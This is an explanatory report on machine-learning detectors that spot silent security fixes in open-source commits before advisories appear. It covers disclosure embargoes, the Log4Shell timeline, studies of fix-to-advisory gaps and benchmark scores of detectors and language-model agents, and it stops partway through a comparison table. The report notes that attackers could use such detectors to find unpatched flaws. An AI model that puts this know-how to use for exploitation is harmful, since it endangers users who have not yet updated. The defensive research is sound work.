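# Detecting security fixes in public code before disclosure: the evidence, and what it means for defenders and attackers

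## How a fix becomes public before the vulnerability does

A silent fix is a change to open-source software that repairs a security flaw without public notice of the flaw. Anyone can read the changed code, but most users learn of the danger only later, when the project publishes a warning. Researchers have trained models to distinguish these fixes from other code changes. A company that depends on the software could use such a model to protect itself early, but an attacker could also use it to find a flaw that most users have not yet patched.

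### Commits, releases and advisories

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which preserves every earlier version. Developers change the code by adding commits. Each commit records one change and consists of a diff, which is the set of lines removed and added, and a short message that explains the change.

A diff that repairs a serious flaw can be tiny. *Silent Vulnerability-fixing Commit Identification Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Vo, Vu and Nguyen, 2023) describes a commit that repairs a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. The commit replaces one line, changing only the limit in a comparison from twice the buffer's size to the buffer's size. A programmer who knows this kind of bug can recognize it from the diff without a commit message.

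The project periodically packages its accumulated commits as a release, a numbered version for people to install. Most users run releases, so a fix that exists only as a commit does not protect them.

An advisory is the public notice that describes a vulnerability and names the affected versions. It usually includes a CVE, the vulnerability's public identifier. MITRE launched the CVE List in 1999, and each record has a number, a description and at least one public reference, according to the CVE Program's *CVE and NVD Relationship*. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies this list. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, says new CVEs typically arrive there within an hour, and analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected products. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. MeriTalk reports that the database still lists all CVEs but adds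 detail only to those that meet its priority criteria. The NVD is also the main source of labelled examples for training detectors.

### From private report to installed update

Most large projects follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately and nobody announces it until a fix is ready. Under the process set out by the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind many widely used projects, the finder writes to a private mailing list. The project team privately investigates, reserves a CVE and agrees on a fix. The team then commits the fix to the public repository, with no reference to security, and builds a release with it. The team publishes the advisory only when it announces the release, or later. Users install the update after that, on their own schedules.

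The period of secrecy is called the embargo, and its length is negotiated. *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the open-source security industry body OpenSSF, lists several norms. A mailing list for Linux distributors allows at most 14 days, the coordination centre CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the report even if no fix exists (with a few exceptions), and Google works to a 90-day deadline.

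The rest of this report relies on two intervals that begin when the fix appears in public. The fix-to-advisory gap ends when the project publishes the advisory. For Apache projects, it lasts at least as long as it takes to prepare a release. The patch gap ends when the fix reaches a user's machine, so it varies between users. For someone who updates only after reading an advisory, the patch gap includes the fix-to-advisory gap plus the time it takes to install the update.

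Not every vulnerability passes through these stages in this order. The Linux kernel project automatically assigns CVEs only after a fix has reached a stable version, so the commit precedes the identifier by rule. The kernel documentation's *CVEs* adds that the possibility of exploitation is "often not evident when the bug is fixed". In such cases, the commit doesn't mention a vulnerability because the developer thought the fix was an ordinary repair, not because anyone was keeping a secret.

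The kernel also handles embargoes differently. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, developers may hold back a finished fix only to coordinate testing and large rollouts, for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Rules introduced with Linux 7.1 in 2026 require anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to skip the private stage and treat the bug as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one at around the same time, often on the same day. In other projects, an outsider may publish a flaw before the developers know about it, or the developers may fix one and never issue an advisory.

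### Log4Shell

The best-known example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that developers had built into thousands of other Java programs. Log4j could look up information on other machines while it wrote a log entry. An attacker who got the right text into a log could therefore make the program fetch and run hostile code. The dates below come from the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel.

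| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reports the flaw privately to Apache |
| 29 and 30 November | Developers open two public pull requests (proposed changes, open to review) |
| 5 December | Apache commits the fix to the public repository |
| 6 December | Apache tags a release candidate, a trial version of the next release |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posts about the flaw on WeChat |
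| 10 December | Apache publishes the release, the CVE and the advisory |

Vo and colleagues write that the fix preceded public disclosure by four days, which is right if the count runs from the commit to the WeChat post. The gap was five days if the count runs to the official advisory, which Goers sent to a public mailing list on the morning of 10 December (*CVE-2021-44228*, 2021). The commit also carried the number of the pull request from 30 November, so a version of the code had been public for ten days by the time of the advisory. Studies of these gaps have to choose start and end points, and the choice can double the measured gap.

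Apache had considered an embargo but judged it impractical for such widely used software. Its developers instead worked in public and kept the wording neutral. The public tracker entry for the change, the Apache Software Foundation's *Limit the protocols JNDI can use and restrict LDAP*, has the category "Bug". It describes limits on the servers and classes that LDAP can reach and does not mention an attack. Ralph Goers, the developer who opened the entry, also sent the advisory that describes the same change. The advisory states that an attacker "can execute arbitrary code loaded from LDAP servers".

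The Board thought it a reasonable hypothesis that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had worked out the flaw by reading the fix in the release candidate, since the company's post analysed that version. BoundaryX did not answer the Board's questions, and the Board could not verify the hypothesis. The Board also found no attacks that clearly grew out of the public code. One technology company saw activity on 1 and 2 December that resembled tests of the Alibaba engineer's own demonstration, and the Board found no other sign that the flaw was used before 9 December. In the Log4Shell case, then, the fix was public before the vulnerability was disclosed, but it is uncertain whether anyone took advantage of that.

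Events after disclosure are much clearer. Five days after disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Many organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. For the owners of those copies, the patch gap lasts years, and only five days of it came before the advisory.

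### Neutral messages and visible code

A commit message that names the flaw reveals it to every reader before users have a fixed release to install. Apache therefore tells its developers not to mention security in commit messages or public trackers until the vulnerability is announced.

OpenSSF recommends that most projects on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, also keep the code for a fix private at first. GitHub lets a team prepare the fix in a private copy and publish it together with the advisory. A project that does this leaves almost no gap between the fix and the advisory. But fewer people review a private fix, so it may fail to solve the problem or may break something else. OpenSSF also notes that GitHub's private copies cannot run a project's automatic tests.

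By contrast, the Apache Software Foundation's security team currently recommends using the normal public process but obscuring the security impact, ideally by including the fix in a more general clean-up of the code. It reserves fully private work for rare situations, such as an unusually dangerous flaw, and doubts that secrecy helps much otherwise. Code that appears without the usual discussion just before a release can itself attract attention. The team acknowledges that outsiders may recognise any public fix as a security fix, and urges projects to release soon afterwards. OpenSSF warns more strongly that attackers can usually study a change and easily derive an attack from it, so withholding the details helps for a few days at most.

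Some developers dislike the practice. Joe, who works on Apache's web server, complained on a project mailing list that the rule "requires committers to lie" about their own changes. Joe would accept that for a critical flaw affecting millions of servers, but Apache applied the rule to trivial flaws too. One component of the web server had its own, faster release schedule, so its users could sometimes install a fix months before anyone was allowed to tell them about the vulnerability. Until then, they had no way to judge whether they needed the new version. Joe proposed naming the CVE in the commit for everything below critical severity. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* similarly warns that fixes and releases not marked as security-related can cause problems for downstream projects and companies.

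Developers settle this trade-off in different ways. Cui, Wu and colleagues point out in *VFCionX* that many commit messages still contain clues, and cite a Linux commit whose message mentions a potential crash. Other messages contain little more than a bug report number. A detector that relies on messages will therefore work well when developers are careless or candid, and badly when they follow the rules. In *VFDelta*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use code-only detection, the usual approach to silent fixes, in which the model is given the code change without the message.

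### The task and its neighbours

Cui and colleagues define the task as a function that maps a commit's message and code changes to a label, 1 if the commit fixes a vulnerability and 0 if it does not. Code-only detection omits the message. The detector must label the commit before any advisory exists and without any hint that this commit, or any other that week, has to do with security.

Matching a known CVE to its fix is easier than spotting a fix before disclosure, because the advisory has already appeared and the searcher knows that a fix probably exists, in which project, and roughly what it should do. Good performance at this matching is therefore weak evidence that a method can provide early warning. Researchers routinely match CVEs to fixes to build their datasets. Cui and colleagues took CVEs published since January 2022, followed the commit identifiers and links in the NVD, and collected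 2,509 fixing commits from five projects.

Finding unknown flaws is a different task, and generally harder, because the code hasn't been repaired and there is no diff to show where the flaw is. The AI-assisted reports that led the Linux developers to change their rules came from this kind of search. A silent fix removes much of that work, since somebody has already found the flaw and changed the lines responsible.

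Other tools take the same kind of input as a fix detector but flag commits likely to introduce flaws. The tasks are similar enough that Vo and colleagues adapted two of these tools, JITLine and JITFine, to detect fixes and used them for comparison. However, a tool's results on flaw-introducing commits do not show how well it detects fixes.

### Four measures of a detector

Suppose a project receives 10,020 commits in a year, of which 20 fix vulnerabilities and 10,000 do not. (The numbers are invented, though fixes are rare in real projects too.) A detector flags 80 commits, of which 16 are real fixes and 64 are false alarms. It misses the other four fixes.

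| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged commits that are real fixes | 16 ÷ 80 | 20% |
| Recall | Share of real fixes that the detector flags | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80) | 0.32 |
| False positive rate | Share of ordinary commits wrongly flagged | 64 ÷ 10,000 | 0.64% |

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average, which here is 0.50. So a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything, or by flagging only one obvious fix.

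Four out of five alarms in this example are false, even though the false positive rate is very low. Ordinary commits outnumber fixes by 500 to one, so even a very small error rate among them produces more alarms than the fixes do. Plain accuracy, the share of all commits judged correctly, is misleading here because this detector scores 99.3%, while one that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

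Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of commits in the test. If the tester kept all 20 fixes but only 100 of the ordinary commits, the detector's recall and false positive rate would stay the same, but it would raise fewer than one false alarm on average, and its precision would rise from 20% to about 96%.

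## How long fixes stay public before anyone is told

The time between a public fix and its advisory limits how much early warning even a perfect detector could give. Several researchers have measured all or part of this gap by looking up when fixes appeared for vulnerabilities that already had public records.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) matched CVEs to the commits that fixed them. In *Open or Sneaky?*, Imtiaz, Khanom and Williams (2021) split the delay before disclosure into the time before the fixed release and the time after it. In *Vulnerability prealerting by monitoring the online repositories of open source projects*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Westfalewicz (2022) looked for any early public trace of a flaw, including bug reports. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*,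 Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) followed fixes in Maven, the main distribution system for Java libraries. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for the longest delays.

| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 CVEs in 682 projects, 2005 to 2016 | First fixing commit | Earliest public notice found | Nearly 70% fixed before the notice, over 50% more than a week before |
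| Imtiaz and colleagues | 2,001 advisories | Last fixing commit | Release with the fix | Median 4 days |
| Imtiaz and colleagues | 3,655 advisories | Release with the fix | Advisory in a database | 69% came after the release, by a median of 25 days |
| Westfalewicz | 14,794 vulnerabilities with a linked commit | First linked commit | Earliest database record | Median 16.7 days |
| Hasan and colleagues | 593 CVEs in Java libraries | Release with the fix | NVD entry | 82% released before the entry |
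| Sridharkumar and colleagues | 20,951 CVEs with an earlier trace on GitHub | First public trace | NVD entry | Mean 219 days, and at least a year for 15% |

Across studies, fixes usually appear in public code before the vulnerability is disclosed, often by weeks. The reported gap varies, largely because studies start and stop measuring at different events.

### From commit to disclosure

Li and Paxson also found that for 21.2% of the CVEs, developers had not committed a fix when the flaw became public, so a detector would have had no fix to find. About a quarter of those flaws were still unfixed 30 days later. Developers had fixed 88.1% of the most severe flaws by the time of disclosure, compared with 58.8% of the mildest. But among flaws fixed by then, severity made no significant difference to how long the fix had been in the repository. Li and Paxson attribute this to release schedules,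 since most projects bundle fixes of every severity into their next periodic release and announce them around then.

*The Sound of Silence* (2020) argues that this order of events is fine, because responsible disclosure requires developers to write and commit the patch first. That is a fair point about the order, but it doesn't explain why the code has to be public for so long, since projects can prepare fixes in private copies, as OpenSSF recommends.

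The commit dates may exaggerate the gap. Git, which most of these projects use to store their code, records when a developer made a commit, which can be earlier than when the project published it. A fix that was kept in a private copy for two weeks and then published with its advisory could look as if it had been public for those two weeks.

Many fixes take more than one commit. In *Beyond a Single Commit*, Dong, Susilo and colleagues (2026) found that 23% of the 3,269 patches they identified in 30 projects consisted of several commits. For these patches, the median time from the first commit to the last was 4.2 days, and about a fifth took more than a month. Developers of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, for example, made a first repair to one flaw on 20 March 2018 and completed it on 5 April, with 586 other commits in between. Li and Paxson measure from the first commit and Imtiaz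 and colleagues from the last, so the two studies would report different gaps for the same multi-commit fix. The first commit is the better starting point for a study of early warning, because it may already reveal the flaw, but a company that installed the code at that point would have had only part of the repair.

### From release to advisory

Imtiaz and colleagues measured the median of 25 days from the release containing a fix to its advisory, so it excludes any time the commit was public before the release. It also covers only the 2,527 advisories that came out after the release, and excludes the other 31%. Adding the median of 4 days from commit to release doesn't give a typical total of 29 days, because the two medians come from different sets of advisories, and the sum of two medians isn't generally the median of the total.

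Users were also better off in those 25 days than before the release, because a fixed version was available. Anyone who updated routinely was already safe, and many others could have learned of the problem from the release notes, without a detector. Imtiaz and colleagues read the notes for 499 pairings of an advisory with a release, and 61.5% mentioned the security fix. The advisory followed after a median of 13 days when the notes mentioned the fix, and 161 days in the 44 cases where notes existed but left it out. The researchers suggest that the developers in those 44 cases may not have realised at the time that they had fixed a vulnerability. A detector would add the most in cases like these, but the sample is small.

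The wait varied a lot between programming languages. Fixes in Maven packages took a median of 13 days to go from commit to release, and the advisory took a median of 43 days more. In npm, the JavaScript equivalent, half of the fixed releases came out within about a day of the fix, and the advisory took a median of 24 days more.

### The Delft estimate

Westfalewicz reports that half of documented vulnerabilities could have been spotted "almost 20 days" before disclosure. This figure includes GitHub issues, which are public bug reports, as well as commits. Commits alone give the 16.7 days in the table. An issue can describe a flaw in plain words before anyone has written a fix, so finding one is a different task from recognising a silent fix.

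The estimate also covers only "documented" vulnerabilities, meaning those whose database records link to something on GitHub. Across all vulnerabilities, including those in commercial software whose code is private, only 9.8% had a public trace a week before disclosure. For packages in PyPI, the main collection of Python software, the share was 52.9%. A company that runs mostly open-source Python code could therefore hope for early warning far more often than one that runs mostly commercial products. But Westfalewicz found these traces by following links that somebody added to the records once the flaw was known, so the figures don't show that anyone could have picked out the traces at the time.

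### Late database entries

Many researchers use the date of a flaw's NVD entry as its disclosure date because it is easy to obtain. To see how closely that date matches the first public notice, Li and Paxson collected dates from about 13,600 pages linked from NVD entries, such as mailing lists and Linux distributors' advisories. The NVD entry came a median of 27 days after the earliest date they could find. For one flaw in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, people discussed the problem on a public mailing list in July 2013, but the NVD entry didn't appear until October 2016.

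A delay of 27 days is about as long as the gaps these studies are meant to measure. A study that times fixes against the NVD could therefore show a gap of about a month even when the project announced the flaw on the day of the fix. This affects both of the 2026 studies in the table. The longer figure may still be right for a company that relies on a scanner fed by the NVD, which learns of the flaw only when the entry appears, but it overstates what a detector could add for a company that follows its suppliers' mailing lists.

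### Why the median is a poor guide

Three quarters of the CVEs that Sridharkumar and colleagues timed had gaps of 150 days or less, but a minority of very long delays raised the mean to 219 days. The team found 3,228 CVEs with a gap of at least a year and examined 94 of them by hand. In these cases, developers took a median of 9 days to fix the flaw, while public disclosure took a median of 619 days. In 65 of the 94 cases, the fix was in the public code well before the NVD entry, and the team found no discussion that explained the wait. One project committed a silent fix in September 2015, and the NVD entry followed in July 2019. Maintainers had misjudged or put off the problem in 27 cases, and 16 cases involved projects that were no longer active.

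Some of these delays probably reflect late paperwork, as with FreeRDP. The sample also includes only CVEs with an earlier trace, so it is weak evidence of how common long gaps are among vulnerabilities in general. But even a few long delays matter, because an attacker who reads commits can pick a flaw that has gone unannounced for months.

A median also gives every vulnerability the same weight, however many people it affects. Hasan and colleagues counted the projects that depended on each vulnerable Java library. The median CVE exposed 9 projects, and the most widespread exposed 4,386. In their full dataset, 9 of the 832 CVEs accounted for 38.6% of the links between a CVE and an exposed project. The gaps for a few widely used libraries therefore matter far more than the median gap. Log4Shell, which affected many projects, had a gap well below the 16.7-day median in the Delft thesis.

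Early availability did not help most of the exposed projects. Hasan and colleagues examined 1,012 upgrades to Java libraries whose developers had fixed a flaw without discussing it publicly and released the fix before the NVD entry. Only 11% of the upgrades took place between the release and the entry, while 88% came after the entry, by a median of 87 days. The researchers could date upgrades for only a small part of all exposed projects. But the results fit the Log4Shell case, and they raise a doubt about early warning, since many of these projects were slow to act even on a public warning. In a sample of public requests and bug reports connected with upgrades, only 7% mentioned the vulnerability, and the rest looked like routine maintenance.

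### Fixes that never get an advisory

All of these studies start with a published record, usually a CVE, and work back to the fix. If a project never announces a flaw it has fixed, the gap between fix and disclosure never ends, but the studies leave it out because there is no record to start from. The published medians therefore cover only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually disclosed.

About a quarter of the advisories in the sample of Imtiaz and colleagues had no CVE and appeared only in the database of the security company Snyk. When such an advisory came after the release of the fix, the median wait was 55 days, compared with 21 days for CVEs. For Ruby packages it was 948 days, based on only 41 advisories. Imtiaz and colleagues think a likely reason is that security researchers and toolmakers search old code for unreported fixes and add them to databases years later. If so, these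 fixes were counted only because someone searched for them, and others like them are presumably still uncounted.

In *Detecting "0-Day" Vulnerability*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a model on more than 4,700 patches linked to CVEs and used it to look for secret security patches, which developers ship without requesting a CVE or describing the flaw in the list of changes. They found 12 in OpenSSL, LibreSSL and BoringSSL, three related libraries that encrypt internet traffic. They suggest that developers keep quiet to protect their reputation or to make their work easier to manage. Because similar programs often share code, a secret fix in one can also lead an attacker to an unrepaired copy of the same flaw in another.

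Those 12 patches show that secret fixes happen even in important security software. Estimating what share of fixes stay secret would also require knowing how many secret fixes the model missed and how many fixes the three libraries made in total.

The share of fixes that never get an advisory remains uncertain, and two other figures don't measure it. Hasan and colleagues classify 43.4% of their 832 CVEs as silently fixed, meaning that the fix had no link to a public discussion of the vulnerability. All of those flaws later received a CVE, so the figure doesn't show how many fixes are never disclosed. Another often-repeated figure is that about 25% of open-source projects fix vulnerabilities silently. This can't be converted into a share of fixes, because many projects fix some flaws silently and others openly. In the Maven data, 51 of the 257 projects did both, and those 51 accounted for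 59% of the CVEs. According to Dong and colleagues, *What lies beneath*, a 2025 study that several members of the *Beyond a Single Commit* team worked on, examines how silent fixes are distributed, how long their "silent window" lasts and what risks they carry.

### Whether faster releases have shortened the gap

These studies cannot show whether faster release cycles in 2026 have changed this delay. Four of the samples end between December 2016 and July 2024, and Hasan and colleagues pool their CVEs instead of comparing them by year.

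More frequent releases would probably have a modest effect at most on how long fixes stay public before anyone is told. Weekly browser releases, for example, shorten the wait between commit and release, which *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) identified as a danger to Firefox users. But in the packages that Imtiaz and colleagues studied, the median wait was only 4 days. The longer delay came after the release, before databases recorded the fix, and releasing more often does not shorten that delay. Faster releases could help more in the slow cases, since a quarter of the fixes in that sample waited at least 20 days for a release.

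Missing data will also affect any attempt to measure a change in 2026. A fix committed in September can appear in a dataset compiled in December only if its advisory came out within three months. Fixes that take longer to announce will be missing, so the most recent gaps will look shorter than they are.

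## Benchmark studies: what detectors look at and how well they score

The delay before disclosure is useful only to someone who can recognise a fix before it is announced. Researchers usually test detectors on past commits, using CVE records to identify the fixes. Some detectors reach an F1 above 0.8, but in tests where fixes make up a far larger share of commits than in a real project. When ordinary commits outnumber fixes by 25 or 30 to one, the best detectors that use only code score about 0.4 to 0.5. In real projects the ratio is usually hundreds to one.

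### Messages and bug reports

An early approach was to search for fixes in developers' commit messages and bug reports. In *Automated identification of security issues from commit messages and bug reports* (2017), Zhou and Sharma represented the words of each message as numbers that reflect how people use them, then combined the outputs of several classifiers. They first discarded every commit whose message contained no security-related words. *Finding A Needle in a Haystack*, by Zhou, Pacheco and colleagues, points out that this filter made the rare fixes easier to find among the remaining commits but threw away the silent ones.

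To measure how many fixes such a filter misses, the same team applied the 2017 word list to the messages of 1,982 known fixes, and only 38% matched. The list also matched almost 59,000 other commits, so only about one in 80 matching messages belonged to a known fix. Cui and colleagues tried a list of 89 terms on five C and C++ projects. It found 16% of the fixes, and about two thirds of the commits it flagged were not fixes.

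Trained models are much better than word lists at identifying security fixes from commit messages, as the recent results below show, but they also depend on developers leaving clues in those messages.

### The diff alone

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues introduced VulFixMiner, which ignores the commit message. It uses CodeBERT, a small language model already trained on code and documentation, to convert the lines removed from and added to each file into a list of numbers. It then averages the lists for all the files in a commit and uses the average to calculate a score between 0 and 1. VulFixMiner ranks new commits by this score so that people can check the most suspicious ones first.

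The team tested it on 143,989 commits from 52 Java and Python projects that were not in the training data. Only 495 of these commits, about one in 290, were labelled as fixes. That proportion is much closer to real conditions than the proportion in most later tests.

The VulFixMiner team did not report an F1 score. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fix above a randomly chosen ordinary commit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. VulFixMiner scored 0.81 on Java and 0.73 on Python. The team also calculated that a reviewer who worked down the ranking until they had read 5% of all the changed lines would find 61% of the fixes for Java, 32% for Python and 49% overall.

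A random forest, a much older and simpler kind of model, had almost the same AUC on Java (0.80), but a reviewer following its ranking would have found only 44% of the fixes. The test was somewhat easier than real monitoring because the team removed unusually large commits and projects with only one known fix.

Some of VulFixMiner's apparent false alarms were real fixes. It gave a high score to 577 commits that were not labelled as fixes. Six security experts examined a random sample of 82 and judged that 29 (35%) did fix vulnerabilities. The experts divided the sample between them, so this figure mostly reflects one person's opinion of each commit. Still, every study that takes its labels from CVE records has this problem, because it counts a fix that nobody reported as a false alarm when a detector finds it.

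Two later detectors developed this approach. Zhou, Pacheco and colleagues (2023), in *CoLeFunDa*, analysed changes function by function, and their model also suggests what type of weakness a commit repairs. This could save reviewers a lot of work, since they would otherwise have to figure out for themselves what was wrong with the old code. For 25 of 40 CVEs, the right type was among the model's first two suggestions. *Just-in-Time Detection of Silent Security Patches* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that CoLeFunDa improved on VulFixMiner's AUC by only 1%, though it did more to reduce the amount of code a reviewer must read. Tang, Kim and colleagues asked for CoLeFunDa's code to test it themselves, but the developers' employer did not allow them to share it.

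VFDelta (Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares the code before and after a change, including a few unchanged lines on either side. It converts each version into a list of numbers and subtracts one from the other to represent the change. On Java commits from the VulFixMiner dataset, it had an F1 of 0.33, which was 77% higher than the best earlier detector's score in the same test. That earlier score works out to about 0.19.

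### Code as a graph

The meaning of a changed line often depends on code elsewhere. A new check on a number matters for security if the program later uses that number to decide where to write in memory, but the diff may not show that use. Some researchers therefore represent the code as a graph, with points for pieces of the program and links for relationships between them, such as one function calling another. A graph neural network, a model that passes information along these links, then classifies the commit as a whole.

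GraphSPD (2023) builds a graph from the changed code and the code it directly depends on. Tang and colleagues ran it on two collections of C and C++ commits. Its F1 score was 0.55 on PatchDB (about 12,000 security fixes and 24,000 other commits from 311 projects) and 0.48 on SPI-DB (about 25,000 commits from the video tool FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU).

These figures may understate GraphSPD's performance. The same table lists its recall as 75% and its false positive rate as 20% on PatchDB. With two ordinary commits for every fix, those rates would produce an F1 of about 0.70. Tang and colleagues were presenting a competing detector, and much of its apparent lead in F1 depends on the table's lower F1 for GraphSPD.

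VFFinder (Vo and colleagues, 2023) represents how a commit alters the grammatical structure of the code, including unchanged statements that affect the changed ones. It was trained on commits up to March 2017 and tested on later ones, from April 2017 to August 2022. It found 99% of the 2,828 fixes in the test, but only 26% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 of 0.41. There were about 30 ordinary commits per fix.

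In an easier test with equal numbers of fixes and ordinary commits, VFFinder found 97% of the fixes with or without the unchanged code, but including that code raised precision from 66% to 80%.

All the detectors described so far predate 2025, and their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The scores are better evidence of which inputs help than of what current models can do.

In *FIXSEEKER*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first studied 11,900 fixes in six programming languages. More than 70% changed the code in several separate places. In most of the cases they examined, these changes were connected, as when a developer adds a safety check to one function and then adapts the functions that call it. Their detector, Fixseeker, builds a graph of these connections.

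Fixseeker's F1 was between 0.83 and 0.86 in C/C++, Java, Python and PHP when the test had one ordinary commit per fix, and between 0.42 and 0.50 when it had 25. Part of this drop may come from a poor choice of cutoff, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Cheng and colleagues also measured precision across all possible cutoffs, and the average for C/C++ was 0.80, so at least one cutoff must give an F1 above 0.50.

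Fixseeker found 84% of fixes for null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use an object that isn't there, but only 62% of fixes for poor input checking. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fixes for memory errors follow recognisable patterns, whereas input checks vary widely and may be spread across a program. Graphs are also slow to build. Fixseeker took an average of 12 to 31 seconds per commit, depending on the project, while VulFixMiner scored one in 0.04 seconds. Fixseeker is fast enough to follow a few projects, but a company that depends on thousands could need a lot of computing power to run it.

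### Language models and the value of the message

Larger language models can take in code and ordinary text together, so many recent detectors have gone back to using commit messages. LLMDA, the detector that Tang and colleagues proposed, combines the diff, the developer's message and an explanation of the change written by GPT-3.5. Its F1 was 0.78 on PatchDB and 0.58 on SPI-DB. (The second figure looks too low for the recall and false positive rate in the same table, which would give about 0.71.)

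Removing the explanations lowered the F1 by only about 0.015 on PatchDB and by less than 0.01 on SPI-DB. LLaMa-7b, a small open-weight model that the team trained on the same data without LLMDA's additional components, scored within about 0.01 of the full system on both datasets. Most of LLMDA's performance therefore seems to come from training a capable language model on examples of fixes.

The AAAI 2026 detector, VFCionX, makes the most use of text. Cui and colleagues added the descriptions and comments from linked bug reports and pull requests to each commit message. One model judges this text, another judges the code, and a third step combines the two. They also tested versions without some of these parts:

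| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 77% | 87% | 0.81 |
| Text only, with linked discussions | 75% | 85% | 0.80 |
| Text only, commit message alone | 70% | 82% | 0.75 |
| Code part only | 55% | 71% | 0.62 |
| Code part only, without the file filter | 50% | 62% | 0.55 |

Adding the code to a model that already had the text raised its F1 by less than 0.02. The code part's score of 0.62 also depends partly on the message, because a language model uses the message to filter out irrelevant files. The last row best indicates how the system would perform on a truly silent fix.

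The text may be less useful elsewhere, for two reasons. About 80% of the fixes came from the Linux kernel, whose developers often describe a bug plainly because they see it as an ordinary bug. The linked discussions may also include comments that people added after the vulnerability was public, which would not be available to an early-warning system. Cui and colleagues do not describe removing such comments.

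They also tested general-purpose models that had not been trained for the task. GPT-4.5 found 92% of the fixes, but 57% of its alarms were false. When given a few worked examples, it raised its F1 from 0.59 to 0.72. That beat all the older trained detectors in the test, including VulFixMiner at 0.47, but not VFCionX. GPT-4.5 was released in early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

### Agents

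An agent is a language model that works in steps, using the result of each action, such as looking something up, to choose the next. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with simpler uses of the same six models on PatchDB. In the plain setup, the model received the diff and gave an answer. The agent could also request an analysis of the diff and more information about the commit. In a third setup, the model received the commit message and, where they existed, the CVE number and type of weakness.

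| Setup | Average precision | Average F1 | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 78% | 0.52 | 20% |
| Model with message and CVE details | 82% | 0.56 | 24% |
| Agent | 80% | 0.47 | 14% |

(The false positive rates for the first two rows are averages of the six individual results. The paper prints 22.6% for plain models, which is the figure for one of the six.)

The agents raised fewer false alarms but missed more fixes. With GPT-4o, for example, the false positive rate fell from 21% to 14%, but recall, calculated from precision and F1, also fell from about 53% to 41%. Precision stayed at 86%, so the agent's alarms were no more reliable.

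RepoSPD, an older graph-based detector trained for this task, outperformed the GPT-4o agent in this test. Its F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent, and its false positive rate of 14.6% was almost the same as the agent's.

The third setup had the best F1, but it could not provide early warning because it uses a CVE number and a published weakness type, which generally don't exist for a silent fix. A CVE number also largely reveals that the change is a security fix.

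The precision figures are misleading too. For most of the models, the published results are consistent with each other only if the test contained about two fixes for every ordinary commit, the reverse of the mix in PatchDB. In the invented project from the first section, with 20 fixes and 10,000 ordinary commits a year, the GPT-4o agent would find about eight of the fixes and raise 1,440 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, compared with the reported 86%.

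The two recent studies disagree about whether worked examples help. Cui and colleagues found that they do, but Han and colleagues found that they lowered precision by 5 to 7 percentage points, perhaps by distracting the models. The newest of the six models in their comparison was GPT-5, from August 2025, and two were small open-weight models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best agents available at the end of 2026, which are far more capable at long software tasks.

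The other recent agent, *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026), instead starts with a published CVE and tries to find the commit that fixed it. A simpler model first selects likely candidates. For each one, the agent looks up the CVE, searches the project's code as it was before the commit, and decides whether the change repairs that flaw. Because Favia needs a known CVE to start from, it cannot flag a fix that nobody has announced.

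Favia's F1 was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the language model, when the other candidates were random commits from the same project, but between 0.37 and 0.56 when the candidates were the ten commits that looked most like the fix. In this harder test, Favia recognised up to 98% of the fixes it was shown, but the first step had included only 48% of all fixes in the ten candidates, so the whole process would miss more than half of all fixes.

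Storhaug and colleagues used another language model to classify the agent's errors. It attributed more than 85% of them to misreading the CVE or to superficial similarities, such as a shared keyword or filename. An agent looking for silent fixes would have no CVE to misread, but also no description to check its conclusions against.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

It would be tempting to put all these detectors in order of F1, but the tests are too different:

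| Detector | Input | Ordinary commits per fix | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFFinder (2023) | Changed and related code | 30 | 0.41 |
| Fixseeker (2025) | Changed code and its connections | 25 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| LLMDA (2025) | Diff, message and generated explanation | 2 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o agent (2025) | Diff, with more information on request | About 0.5 | 0.56 |
| VFCionX (2026) | Diff, message and linked discussions | 9 | 0.81 |

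The two highest-scoring detectors could read the commit message and were tested on fewer than ten ordinary commits per fix. VFFinder and Fixseeker had neither advantage, so their lower scores don't show that they are worse detectors.

Several teams have used VulFixMiner as a baseline, and its results show how much scores depend on the test. Each team trained it using the team's own data, so the results are for separately trained versions of one design.

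| Who ran VulFixMiner | Ordinary commits per fix | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, balanced test | 1 | 0.73 to 0.79 |
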